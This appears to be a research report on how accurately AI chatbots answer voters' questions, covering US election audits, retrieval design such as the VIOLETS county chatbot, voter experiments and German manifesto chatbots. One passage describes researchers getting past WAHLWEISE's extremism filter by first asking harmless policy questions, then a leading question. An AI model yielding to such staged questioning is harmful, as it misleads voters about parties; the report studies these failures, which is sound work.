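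Pennsylvania election officials could once reject a postal ballot solely because the date on its outer envelope was missing or wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues report that a 2025 court ruling ended this. The researchers asked six models whether a voter would be told about a mistake on a postal ballot. All six produced the false claim, in at least one language, that a date error alone could disqualify the ballot. The published counts imply that nine of the 12 answers were outdated or false. This false claim does little harm to a voter who still has the envelope and fills in the date, but someone who has already posted an undated ballot may wrongly conclude that their vote is lost.

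Minnesota used to require the witness for an absentee ballot to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. Since 2024, any US citizen aged 18 or over can be the witness. When the researchers asked which documents an absentee voter needs, seven of the 12 answers were outdated or false, and many of them gave the old witness requirement. A Minnesotan studying in another state could believe they need a notary even though their roommate qualifies as a witness.

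An early knowledge cutoff doesn't fully explain these errors. The Arizona and Minnesota laws changed in 2024, and the Pennsylvania ruling came in August 2025. The tests were run in June 2026 with web search turned on, so the models could have found the current rules. But both the training data and the web also contained years of older text with the previous rules.

Some other errors do seem to come from old training data. DeepSeek gave election dates from 2024 15 times and called the current election cycle 2025 in 36 answers. Claude Sonnet made the first error nine times and the second three times. The second error is unlikely to have come from web pages, since few pages about the 2026 elections would say they take place in 2025.

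The causes of errors seem to differ by state. In Arizona, no model gave accurate and complete answers more than 70% of the time, and the best and worst models were only 23 percentage points apart. De la Fuente and colleagues take this as a sign that current information was hard for every model to find. Scores varied more widely in Ohio (30% to 83%) and North Carolina (27% to 87%). Because some models did well in those two states, the researchers attribute most of the errors there to differences in the models' abilities.

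### Conditional rules stated as absolute

The model makes some errors even though it can produce the correct rule. When the researchers asked directly about the four identification digits on Utah's postal ballot envelopes, most answers mentioned that officials can check the signature instead.

Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, 27 didn't mention the digits, five gave the requirement without the signature-check exception, and four explained both. The five partial answers could mislead a voter more than the 27 that omitted the subject, because a voter who has posted an envelope without the digits would reasonably read "you must include four digits" to mean that their ballot won't count. The same models gave the full rule when asked directly, so missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation for the omissions.

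Ohio's rules for people who have moved caused a similar problem. The researchers asked whether someone who had missed the deadline to change their address could still vote, and seven of the 12 answers were outdated or false. The models often named the wrong polling place and exaggerated the consequences of casting a provisional ballot at the wrong location. Officials set a provisional ballot aside until they have confirmed that the voter is eligible. A careful official would first ask where the voter had moved from and to.

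The correct answer to many voting questions depends on facts about the user that aren't in the question. A chatbot's best response would often be to ask for those facts, but right-or-wrong grading discourages this. Kalai and colleagues note that such grading gives no credit for requesting clarification, just as it gives none for "I don't know". Their theory also leaves out questions that depend on missing facts about the user, so its formula for guessing covers only part of the problem.

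### Different answers to the same question

The most detailed record of how models' election answers change over time is *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). Almost every day from July to November 2024, the researchers asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions, made by wording 573 basic questions in 22 ways, for example by adding "I am a Democrat". Eight of the models had no internet access, so news from the presidential campaign couldn't directly affect their answers.

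The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured its cosine distance from the average list for the same model and question over the whole period. This distance is 0 when two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated. It detects changes in wording and content but doesn't measure whether an answer became more or less accurate.

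The answers of models without internet access shifted abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the October shift has a clear explanation. OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o behind its developer interface at that time. The 3 September shift affected several Claude and GPT models, mainly on predictions and exit polls, and was much less visible in answers to questions about the election process. Before that date, when asked for a vote forecast, Claude typically began by saying that an accurate prediction wasn't possible. Afterwards, it more often began with an apology and a refusal.

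A simultaneous change at two rival companies is odd, especially since the researchers used fixed versions of some Claude models. A change in the researchers' software could have caused it, but they report no such change and do not settle on a cause.

Answers also fluctuated between these dates, even though the researchers had set the models' temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at zero the same question should produce the same answer. When asked on different days for recent stories that might affect Joe Biden's campaign, Gemini 1.0 Pro focused once on his son's business dealings and another time on classified documents and his age. Cen and colleagues couldn't identify the source of this variation. Most of the changes they examined closely were small.

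The models in this study are now old, and voters use public chatbots, not the developer interfaces that the researchers relied on. Newer monitoring has found similar changes on other political topics. AI Watchman, a project run by Metaxa and Engler, repeats the same questions every week. Its preliminary results suggest that GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication in 2025, and returned to its usual rate a week later. Metaxa and Engler list possible reasons for such changes, including unannounced adjustments to a model and new standing instructions from the company. Because of these changes, voters can encounter an error again after a company has fixed it.

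### What retrieval can and cannot remove

Retrieval helps most with rare facts. If a county publishes a polling-place address and the software finds the page, the model can give the address even if it seldom appeared in the training text. Retrieval can also correct facts that have changed since the model's training cutoff. De la Fuente and colleagues found that only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and they suspect that the model hadn't searched before giving them. This fits the idea that retrieval helps, but it doesn't prove that searching would have fixed those answers, because the models may have skipped the search more often on some kinds of question than on others.

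Retrieval can also bring old pages into an answer. The Arizona deadline shows that restricting the search to official websites might not be enough. The software would still need to check which election a page applies to and whether a later act or court ruling has overridden it.

Kalai and colleagues point out that models with search also have an incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds no clear answer. Even when a model finds the right page, its answer may leave out the exceptions. For example, a page about Utah's postal ballots might explain the signature check in its last paragraph, and a short answer to a general question could omit it.

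Retrieval can also make answers vary more, because search results change. Cen and colleagues found that models with internet access often gave more varied answers than the same models without it. Part of that difference came from the study's limit on answer length, which cut off many of the searching models' replies before they reached the answer.

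## How does a system answer from official election information?

The most common method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches a copy of election offices' websites or the whole open web. Other systems look up dates and polling places in a database compiled with election offices, or match questions to answers that officials have already written. Databases are probably the safest choice for dates and addresses because the software picks a record by place and election, not by how well its wording fits the question. However, they cover fewer kinds of questions than web pages, and every design depends on what election offices make available.

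### One county's chatbot, step by step

VIOLETS (Voter Information from Official Local Election Trusted Sources) is a RAG chatbot for voters in Montgomery County, Maryland. Its developers planned to test it in a randomised trial during the November 2026 election. The University of Maryland's project page, *VIOLETS*, describes how the chatbot works. The first four steps below happen before any voter asks a question, and the rest happen each time someone asks one.

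1. Crawl: a program copies pages from the websites of the Maryland State Board of Elections and the Montgomery County Board of Elections.
2. Filter: the developers keep only content relevant to the 2026 midterm election.
3. Cut: software divides the pages into passages of about 512 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one, so a passage has roughly 380 words. Each passage keeps a label with its source.
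4. Convert: an embedding model, a program that represents meaning as numbers, turns each passage into a long list of numbers called a vector. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores them.
5. Retrieve: the same embedding model turns the voter's question into a vector, and the database returns the seven passages whose vectors are closest to it.
6. Write the prompt: software combines the seven passages and their source labels with the question, the earlier conversation and instructions on how to behave.
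7. Generate: a language model writes an answer from this prompt.
8. Check: software deletes any link that isn't on a list of approved official addresses. If the passages contain too little to answer the question, it passes the question to a person.

A diagram of the chatbot, *VIOLETS System Architecture*, includes a sample exchange in which a user asks for the 2026 election's registration deadline. VIOLETS answers Tuesday 13 October and links to the state board's website. The model only has to find this date in seven passages totalling about 3,600 tokens, or 2,700 words. VIOLETS uses one of OpenAI's smaller, cheaper models for the task, GPT-4o-mini according to the project page or GPT-5-nano according to the diagram.

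Splitting the pages into passages can separate a rule from its exception. A version of VIOLETS for Utah might retrieve the rule about the four identification digits and miss the passage about the signature check.

The link check removes links to blogs, news sites and made-up addresses on unofficial websites. But it doesn't test whether the linked page contains the deadline in the answer, and deleting a bad link doesn't delete the sentence that cited it. If the approved list contains whole websites instead of single pages, an invented address on the state board's site would also get through. The developers planned to test separately whether the links work and whether official sources support the answers.

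VIOLETS isn't meant to answer questions about other states, past elections or which candidate to choose. Answering a question about a party's plans requires different documents. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) describes Wahl.Chat, which appeared a few weeks before Germany's 2025 federal election and used RAG to answer from party manifestos and other sources. Every answer linked to its sources so that users could check it.

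### How an old page can outrank the current one

VIOLETS ranks passages by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. For a question *q* and a passage *p*, each with *n* numbers, it is

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*p*ₙ) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)

Here |*q*| is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

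Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no simple meaning. Suppose instead that a vector has only three, which measure how much a text is about registration, deadlines and other voting matters. In this example, an election office's website has two relevant pages. One is left over from 2024 and contains little more than "The deadline to register is October 15, 2024." The other, written for 2026, explains who can register, how to do it and what happens afterwards, and gives the new deadline near the end.

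| Text | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Question: "When is the deadline to register?" | (1, 1, 0) | |
| 2024 page | (2, 2, 1) | 4 / (√2 × 3) ≈ 0.94 |
| 2026 page | (2, 1, 2) | 3 / (√2 × 3) ≈ 0.71 |

The 2024 page ranks first because it is almost entirely about the deadline. Adding "2026" to the question might not change the order, since the year contributes little to the meaning of either page.

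With seven places to fill, VIOLETS would probably retrieve both pages, and the model would have to choose between two dates. But old pages can also fill all seven places and leave out the current one. For example, an office that had kept separate deadline pages for the primary and general elections in each of the past four election years would have eight old pages.

A date filter fixes this by removing old pages before the ranking. Each passage has a label with the date of the election it concerns, and the software discards every passage whose label isn't 3 November 2026. This removes the 2024 page, so the 2026 page comes first with the same score of 0.71. VIOLETS filters earlier, when the developers build the collection, so old passages should never reach the database.

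Labelling the pages correctly is difficult, and the project page doesn't explain how VIOLETS does it. A filter for "2026" would also keep pages about that year's primary. It might drop a page on identification rules that mentions no year because the rules rarely change. The date of a page's last edit is also unreliable, since a redesign can update every page on a website at once.

A minimum similarity score can't replace the date filter. Suppose the software passed a question to a person whenever no passage scored above 0.8. It would still answer with the outdated 2024 deadline, because that passage scored 0.94. If the 2024 page were removed, the software would pass the question to a person, even though the collection contained the right answer in a passage that scored 0.71.

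A similarity search can return a page for the wrong place as well as the wrong date. In ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026), West Virginia's secretary of state, Kris Warner, gave the example of a voter who asks about Harrison County without naming the state, when seven other states also have a Harrison County. VIOLETS avoids this by covering a single county. A national chatbot has to ask where the voter lives or work it out from other information, and if it gets the location wrong, it can retrieve a current, official page that doesn't apply to that voter.

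### Other sources of election answers

A chatbot can get election information from copies of official websites or in other ways. The main designs differ in who keeps the information current, and many products combine several.

| Source of the answer | Who maintains it | Errors it helps prevent | What it can't cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied official pages, as in VIOLETS | Election offices write the pages, and developers must copy them again after changes | Invented rules and rules from other places | Anything the offices haven't published as readable text |
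| Open web search with links | The owner of each website | Ignorance of events since the model's training | Facts that no searchable page has yet caught up with |
| Structured voting data | Specialist researchers working with election offices | Old dates and addresses in the wrong jurisdiction | Many small jurisdictions and unusual personal situations |
| Live vote counts | The Associated Press (AP) | Guessed or outdated results | Voting rules and certified results |
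| Prepared questions and answers | Usually the election office | Loose rewording of a rule that officials have worded carefully | Questions that nobody anticipated |

Open web search covers the most subjects, but nobody is responsible for all the material it draws on. In States United Democracy Center's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026), the organisation's president, Joanna Lydgate, notes that Wikipedia accounted for more than 12% of the sources cited in its tests, and objects that nobody who runs elections is accountable for what appears there. States United also found incomplete lists of candidates, which Luis Lozada, head of the nonprofit Democracy Works, attributes to systems that retrieve information only periodically. His explanation is plausible, but his organisation supplies an alternative to web search.

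Adding more links doesn't by itself make answers accurate. The seven products that Gardner describes gave about ten citations per answer (1,571,181 citations across 151,872 answers), but in the October sample, about one in seven answers on voting logistics was outdated or wrong on a stated fact.

### Whether the model searches at all

Web search can help only if the model uses it. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports how often two of its models searched the web when asked about the US midterms. The company wrote more than 200 prompts about candidates, voting procedures, polling, election dates and key races, with three variations of each. Claude Opus 4.7 ran a search for 92% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%.

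These rates may be lower for ordinary questions. All three of Anthropic's published examples mention the 2026 midterms, which strongly suggests that the answer requires recent information. The Nevada voter's question, "Can I still register, and where?", contains no year, so a model might treat it as a general question about registration and answer from training.

The rates also don't measure whether the model found the right page or used it correctly. In the June audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, only 64% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to ordinary questions in English were accurate and complete, even with web search turned on. If the model searched about as often there as in Anthropic's test, most of its faulty answers came after a search. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions were different, but it suggests that raising the search rate to 100% would fix only a small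 share of the faulty answers.

### Records compiled with election offices

A structured database stores each fact in its own field, such as the election, the jurisdiction, the registration deadline and the address of a polling place. The software looks up the right record and gives it to the model or displays it directly. A deadline from 2024 can't outrank the one for 2026, because the software looks up records by election.

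Google's Civic Information API lets other programs look up official election information. According to Google's *Elections*, a program sends a voter's registered address and gets back polling places, early voting sites, contests and contact details for election officials. The address also identifies which Harrison County the voter means. Google's *What is the Civic Information API?* says that some of the data come directly from state and local officials and that partners collect the rest from official sources.

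Democracy Works supplies much of the voting information in the major chatbots. About 10,000 election jurisdictions publish their information in different ways, according to its *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026). Its *Our Research Process* describes how researchers start with state and local election websites, then phone or email officials, and compare several official sources where they exist. Staff check each election's dates, deadlines and rules in two rounds, and state election offices help review elections at state level and above. The organisation doesn't use generative AI to research or write its voting guidance. Its records cite their sources and show when staff collected, reviewed and updated them, according to its *Comprehensive Data for Thousands of Elections*. A developer could use those dates to reject a record that nobody has reviewed recently.

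This process should prevent many of the errors that a web search lets through, but it has gaps. When officials haven't yet confirmed a date, the researchers sometimes calculate it from legislation. They track new bills and cross-check their reading of the law, but a temporary act like Arizona's 2024 change to the signature deadline is easy to misread. Coverage of small places is also limited. *Our Research Process* gives a usual minimum of 5,000 voters, with exceptions for smaller jurisdictions where at least 100 people use TurboVote, the organisation's voter service. In announcing its partnership with OpenAI, Democracy Works (2026) instead gives a threshold of 5,000 people, which would include some places with fewer than 5,000 voters.

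The data on candidates and ballot measures come from Ballotpedia, an independent nonprofit encyclopedia, rather than from election offices. Ballotpedia may well be accurate, but no clerk is responsible for keeping it complete. States United found that chatbots left out the most when listing candidates, so the database has its weakest official backing on one of the subjects where chatbot answers most need improvement.

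ChatGPT, Google's products and Claude adopted this data for the 2026 midterms. In ChatGPT, it covers registration, deadlines, voting locations and other requirements. OpenAI made it available across languages in the United States, with links to official election sources. English and Spanish answers that use the same record should at least give the same date, but this may not close the gap, because most of the extra faults in Spanish were missing details and exceptions.

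Google has combined data from state and local governments with data from Democracy Works. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) announced interactive tools with polling places and registration deadlines for AI Overviews (the summaries above search results), AI Mode (Google's conversational search) and the Gemini app. Anthropic, which had planned a banner that sent Claude's users to TurboVote, announced later, in mid-October, that it would also add official voting information and live results, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported that Claude was expected to answer questions about polling places and identification later that month. The new information therefore came too late for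 voters who asked Claude about registration in September, when many still had time to register.

Systems need a different source for election results because the counts change by the minute on election night. Associated Press (AP) reporters collect counts at precincts and county offices, and AP compares them with official websites and data feeds. ChatGPT shows these counts after the polls close for elections in the United States and Brazil, under an agreement that lasts through the 2028 US elections, according to *OpenAI partners with AP, targets cyber threats in major election integrity push*. Google's products also carry AP results. A live count can stop a chatbot from naming a winner based on an old forecast, but it can't determine the outcome of a recount. OpenAI notes that election officials remain the authority on certified results.

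### Prepared questions and answers

An election office can also write answers to common questions in advance. Software then matches a voter's question to the most similar prepared question and either shows the official answer unchanged or has a model rephrase it. Showing the answer unchanged prevents a model from dropping an exception, but the software can still choose the wrong answer.

Marion County, Indiana, planned a chatbot of this kind for its website and call centre. *AI Voter Help Hub* (Chatfield, 2026) describes collecting the voter registration office's written procedures and voter materials for the system, with a pilot due in April and May. The office planned to measure the accuracy of the answers and whether fewer people phoned on election day. A fall in calls would be hard to interpret, because voters who got a confident wrong answer would also have no reason to phone.

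Someone has to keep the prepared answers current and anticipate what voters will ask. "When is the deadline?" is easy to anticipate, but it is much harder to anticipate a question from a student who moved between counties last week and has already requested a postal ballot in one of them, and the prepared answers may not cover it.

### When the official pages fall short

An answer based on official pages can't be much better than those pages. *Do Voters Get the Information They Want?* (Rawte, Scott and colleagues, 2024) collected frequently asked questions and their answers from election websites in all 50 states and from the nonprofit League of Women Voters. It scored each state by averaging four measures: how easy the text was to read, how closely answers matched their questions, how positive the tone was, and how well the material covered the main topics.

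The average score was 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Six states scored more than one standard deviation above the average, and four scored more than one below it. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a page that was clear and positive in tone could have scored well even if it gave the wrong deadline.

The differences in coverage between states are more informative than the scores. Michigan had 123 questions and answers in the topic analysis, while South Dakota, Wisconsin, Nebraska and Montana each had fewer than 12, and Mississippi had the fewest. A chatbot limited to a list that short would have to decline to answer most questions. Rawte and colleagues recommend at least 50 questions on five or more topics. Their counts may not be fully reliable, because the paper gives identical figures for Maryland and Minnesota in every column of its data summary,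 which is almost certainly an error.

The paper's examples of registration deadlines illustrate the official information a chatbot has to answer from. Massachusetts sets the deadline at 10 days before an election and California at 15. Georgia's answer begins with "You can register any time", followed by a requirement to register at least 30 days before the election and an instruction to look at the dates.

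None of the three passages gives a calendar date. A rule like "15 days before" doesn't become outdated after every election, but the model has to find the date of the right election and count backwards. Thirty days before 3 November 2026 was Sunday 4 October, and Georgia's answer doesn't specify whether a deadline that falls on a Sunday moves to another day. A database that stores the final date in its own field removes this step.

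Election offices may also leave old pages online. The Montgomery County Board of Elections website, one of the two that VIOLETS crawls, links to all of the board's media advisories, which may include some from past elections. A chatbot without a date filter could rank an old notice above the current one.

Some current information isn't in the text of a page. The Montgomery County Board of Elections, for example, has a page for election videos and a 24-hour telephone hotline for voters. A crawler that copies only text would miss anything that officials explain only in a video or over the phone. It would also miss the words in scanned notices unless the developers add software that reads text from images.

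If a jurisdiction publishes no usable information online, a search may return only unofficial pages. Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* (2026) warns that false information can fill this "data void", including pages planted to mislead AI systems. It doesn't estimate how many jurisdictions are affected, and Democracy Works has an interest in the argument because it offers the missing data. The mechanism is still plausible, because a model may write an answer even when its search finds nothing official.

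When VIOLETS lacks information, it passes the question to a person, which works only while someone is available to reply. Democracy Works tries to fill the gap earlier. Its *Building Trust in Elections Data* explains that when government websites have no answer, the organization's researchers contact election officials directly. Its data usually leave out the smallest jurisdictions, so voters there may have to call the officials themselves.

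## Does using official sources make answers more accurate?

Official sources probably do make answers more accurate when the model receives a current passage that plainly answers the question. The best evidence concerns party positions. In one benchmark, three models conveyed clear passages almost without error, but did worse when the passage was vague, missing or in conflict with another. The evidence on voting procedure is weaker. Chatbots that cite mostly government websites aren't consistently more accurate than other chatbots, and experiments with voters have compared grounded chatbots with voter guides or ordinary searching, not with ungrounded chatbots.

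### Do chatbots that cite official pages do better?

In the June audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, the six models gave 9,757 citations in their answers to ordinary voter questions. Of these, 5,806 (60%) were to government websites, and about a quarter were to civic nonprofits. The models rarely cited social media, except for Meta's Muse Spark, where it made up 4% of citations. Muse Spark's most-cited source outside government was Instagram, which Meta owns.

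The models that cited official sources most were not always the most accurate, so the use of these sources doesn't seem to explain the differences between models. GPT-5.5 came first in accuracy, and 95% of its citations were to government pages. Gemini came second, well ahead of the other four, with only 38%, the lowest share of the six. The four weaker models all took more than half of their citations from government sites.

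Gemini linked to more government pages than GPT-5.5, even though they made up a smaller percentage of its citations. Gemini gave 2,648 citations in 300 answers, almost nine per answer, while GPT-5.5 gave 867, or about three. About 1,006 of Gemini's citations were to government pages, or 3.4 per answer, compared with about 824 for GPT-5.5, or 2.7 per answer. Gemini's percentage is lower because it also cited five or six other pages per answer.

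Even a strong correlation across six models wouldn't isolate the effect of grounding, because the models also differ in size, training and search software. GPT-5.5 might have done just as well with pages from nonprofits. A citation shows which page the answer links to, but the model may have taken the deadline from its training and added the link afterwards, or taken it from an official page that was two years old. To measure the effect of grounding, researchers would have to give the same model the same question and change only the documents.

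The answers without citations look like better evidence, since only a third were complete. But fewer than one in ten were complete in Spanish, so the share in English must have been above a third. If the lack of a search were the only problem, it would probably hurt both languages about equally. Perhaps the models learned more about American voting rules from English text, so their English answers suffer less when they don't search.

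States United sorted all 3,481 links from its second round of tests on ChatGPT and Google by type.

| Type of source | Links | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State and local government | 1,445 | 41.5% |
| Nonprofits that the researchers considered trustworthy | 822 | 23.6% |
| News | 521 | 15.0% |
| Wikipedia | 429 | 12.3% |
| Mixed or unreliable, including Reddit and YouTube | 264 | 7.6% |

The government share is lower than in the ISD audit, partly because States United also asked who was running for office. ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia for those questions, averaging 5.6 Wikipedia links per answer about candidates for governor and between 6.4 and 6.8 for secretary of state and attorney general. Almost none of either company's answers about candidates linked directly to a state election website.

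Reliance on Wikipedia doesn't seem to explain the incomplete lists of candidates. ChatGPT's lists for governor had the fewest Wikipedia links of the three but left candidates out far more often than the other two. The number of candidates probably mattered more, especially in Arizona's crowded race for governor. The link counts can't explain factual accuracy either, because the researchers found no factual errors in that round. States United calls the study descriptive rather than causal.

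### A direct test in Maryland

The University of Maryland planned something close to the right experiment for VIOLETS, its chatbot for voters in Montgomery County. Before the launch, the team would put identical questions to VIOLETS and to plain GPT-4o-mini, which has no access to the official documents. The test works as follows:

1. A language model writes questions that voters might ask about procedure, eligibility, postal and early voting, results and election integrity, and unusual cases such as a voter without ID.
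2. VIOLETS and GPT-4o-mini each answer them.
3. Another language model, which can search the web, scores each answer for truthfulness from 0 to 100.
4. The researchers review answers below a threshold and adjust VIOLETS before voters use it.

The project page gives no scores. If VIOLETS also runs on GPT-4o-mini, the two systems differ mainly in their documents and surrounding software. If it runs on GPT-5-nano, as described in *VIOLETS System Architecture*, part of any improvement could come from the different model.

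The grading has weaknesses too. A model that checks answers on the web can find the same outdated pages that mislead chatbots. The team also planned to measure how similar in meaning both systems' answers are to official answers to real questions from constituents. This would probably miss some of the worst errors, because "The deadline is 13 October" and "The deadline is 15 October" are nearly identical by that measure. The comparison model has neither documents nor search, but many voters use chatbots that search the web, so a better score for VIOLETS wouldn't show that it is more accurate than ChatGPT.

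For the November 2026 election, the university planned a randomised trial with residents of the county. One group would ask VIOLETS questions, a second would search for official election information, and a third would answer questions unrelated to elections. The researchers expected VIOLETS to increase knowledge of voting procedures, trust in local election officials and the likelihood of voting, and to reduce belief in election conspiracies. The project page describes this design but reports no results.

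The trial could show whether a chatbot informs people better than searching does, but not whether official documents make a chatbot more accurate, because no group uses a chatbot without them.

*Disseminating Authentic Public Messages using Chatbots* (Gupta, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes ElectionBot-SC, an older South Carolina project that offered both grounded and ungrounded answers. During the 2024 campaign, users at a university could switch between Google Search, the language model Mixtral 8x7B without official documents, and a set of 41 prepared questions and answers from the state's election website and the League of Women Voters.

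The paper gives an example but no error rates. All three sources gave the right date for the 2024 general election. The language model added unrequested speculative details, while the prepared answer was short and named its source. The prepared system declined to answer when asked whether Republicans would win. The example suggests that prepared answers are easier to control, but a national election date is too easy a question to show whether they are more accurate.

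The collection also included seven official answers from 2022 that the state election office had dropped from its 2024 list. The developers kept them because they still seemed relevant, and they may well have been right.

### What experiments with voters measured

The clearest results on a chatbot built from an official document come from California. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 voters in October 2024 and randomly assigned half to a web page where they could read the state's official voter guide. The other half could question BallotBot, which ran on GPT-4o-mini and retrieved its information from the same guide.

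Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions about one ballot measure, on the minimum wage, rent control, or penalties for theft and drug crimes. They earned 20 cents for each correct answer and could consult their source throughout. Two questions were basic, with answers in the first page or two of the guide's section, and three were in-depth, with answers further on. One in-depth question was what share of Californians live in places that already have local rent control.

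People using BallotBot got 10.6% of the in-depth questions wrong, compared with 24.3% for people using the guide, and were about seven seconds faster per question. On the basic questions, BallotBot made no clear difference to accuracy, and people took about five seconds longer with it. This pattern makes sense if BallotBot mainly helped people find passages deep in a long document.

People who read the guide had the official text on their screens and still got about a quarter of the in-depth questions wrong. Publishing correct answers is therefore not enough, because voters also have to find and understand them. BallotBot also cut the share of in-depth questions on which people were highly certain of a wrong answer from about 25% to 11%.

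The benefit didn't last. About a week later, Ash and colleagues gave participants a similar quiz without access to either source, and the two groups did equally well. This may not matter much for a deadline, since a voter can ask again or write the date down.

The conditions favoured grounding because the researchers wrote the questions from the guide, so it contained every answer, and it covered only one election. The 10.6% measures the participants' answers, not BallotBot's, and participants may have misread a correct reply or known the right answer despite a bad one. Since everyone had official information, the experiment can't show how much worse GPT-4o-mini would have been without the guide.

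Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a larger experiment, which measured the reactions of 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. During the 2024 campaign, one group used an AI voter guide based on data from Ballotpedia, and the other used whatever source of election information they preferred. Those with the AI guide rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with the other group, they reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party's supporters, and they chose candidates who better matched their policy preferences.

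User ratings don't show whether a chatbot's answers are accurate, because people who ask about an election usually don't know the answer already and can't reliably tell whether it is true. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland et al., 2025) tested a voting-advice chatbot with 331 people in Germany before the 2024 European Parliament election. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o without retrieval, and participants still found it informative, so good ratings alone don't show that a chatbot's answers are grounded in sources. Many participants did hold back their trust, partly because the chatbot didn't disclose its sources.

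The better match between preferences and candidates is closer to a test of accuracy, because false information about candidates should make the match worse. However, the AI guide may have helped just by getting people to compare candidates on the issues. The other group could have used any source, from a newspaper to a friend, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grounding. Ballotpedia also isn't an official source.

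*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes the same experiment and a national survey. Many American adults in the survey were open to getting voter information from AI but worried about accuracy and bias. The article calls for independent evaluation. Stanford has since planned a separate audit of VoteMate, an assistant that answers from Democracy Works' data, Ballotpedia and other sources. The audit will compare VoteMate with leading language models on accuracy, neutrality and which questions they answer.

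### Two German chatbots that answered from manifestos

Germany's Wahl-O-Mat is a convenient way to check chatbots' answers about parties' plans. The Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes this online questionnaire of political statements before each major election. The parties themselves say whether they agree, disagree or are neutral on each statement, and can explain why.

*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* used the parties' answers to test two chatbots before the federal election of February 2025. Wahl.Chat combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with party manifestos and web search, while WAHLWEISE combined Meta's Llama model with manifestos. The researchers asked each chatbot where five parties stood on 38 statements. They asked every question twice, once offering "neutral" as a choice and once asking only whether the party agreed, for a total of 380 questions per chatbot.

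Wahl.Chat's answers differed from the parties' own answers in 25% of cases, from 21% for the far-right AfD to 32% for the Greens. WAHLWEISE's answers differed in 54% of cases.

These figures overstate the number of errors. In the Wahl-O-Mat, a party can agree with a statement that its manifesto never mentions, and a chatbot limited to the manifesto should then reply that it found no position. For WAHLWEISE, the researchers counted such replies, and refusals, as "neutral", so they were mismatches whenever the party had agreed or disagreed.

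Wahl.Chat gave the opposite of the party's position in 21 of the 380 cases (5.5%). The other mismatches, nearly four in five of all mismatches, are easier to excuse because either the party's position or Wahl.Chat's answer was "neutral".

In one of the reversed answers, Wahl.Chat inferred that the liberal FDP might oppose still allowing new heating systems to run entirely on fossil fuels. The party had agreed that they should be allowed. The chatbot cited the FDP's support for climate-friendly heating, carbon trading and openness to different technologies, but the last of these suggests that the party would agree. A better search might not have helped, because the chatbot seems to have had relevant material and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

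WAHLWEISE also gave a wrong answer on a subject that the manifesto did cover. The centre-left SPD's manifesto explicitly supported further military aid to Ukraine, but the chatbot replied that the party had taken no clear position. Its search may have missed the passage, or the model may not have used it.

WAHLWEISE's answers often changed with the form of the question. In 99 of the 190 combinations of a party and a statement, it described the party as neutral or in favour when the question offered three choices, but as opposed when the question asked only whether the party agreed. The opposite change never occurred. The manifestos were the same for both questions, so at least one answer in each of those 99 pairs misreported the party's position.

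Some questions have no answer in any manifesto. WAHLWEISE's filter blocked most direct questions about extremist groups, but the researchers got past it by asking about education and digital policy first. They then asked which party was most likely to share the values of a right-wing extremist group that Germany has banned, which implied that one of the parties must fit. WAHLWEISE named the FDP and said that both had a "liberal and cosmopolitan attitude".

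The study can't show whether the manifestos made answers better, because the researchers didn't ask models that weren't given the manifestos for the parties' positions. They tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek, but asked for the models' own views on the statements. The products also changed quickly, and in spot checks about a week after the main tests, the researchers couldn't reproduce all of their results, particularly for Wahl.Chat.

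### When the evidence is missing or contradictory

A wrong answer from a public chatbot could come from its search or from its language model. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) removed the search and chose the text each model received. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash on the 2025 national elections in Germany and the Netherlands. They took the text from the parties' own explanations in the Wahl-O-Mat and its Dutch equivalent, StemWijzer, and rewrote it in a standard form.

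One statement, for example, was that all German motorways should have a general speed limit. In the basic version, the model received a party's clear explanation of its position and had to say where the party stood. In the other versions, the researchers removed the explanation, made it vague, set it beside a conflicting passage from another party, hid it among four similar but irrelevant passages, or replaced it with the position of the party furthest away ideologically.

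| What the model received | Average score, Germany |
|---|---|
| A clear explanation | 97% |
| A clear explanation among irrelevant passages | Within 1 point of 97% |
| An opposing party's position in place of the real one | Within 1 point of 97% |
| No explanation | 86% |
| A vague explanation | 85% |
| Two conflicting explanations | 80% |

Three smaller language models judged each reply using yes-or-no questions, such as whether it added unsupported claims, criticised the party or sounded more certain than the text justified. The final score is an average of faithfulness to the text, impartiality and appropriate confidence, not the share of answers that were correct.

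The third row of the table is the best evidence that grounding can work. The models reported the supplied position even when it was the opposite of the party's real one, which was probably in their training data. The same behaviour should help when a rule, such as a registration deadline, has changed since the model was trained. But if the supplied page is out of date, the model may repeat the old rule.

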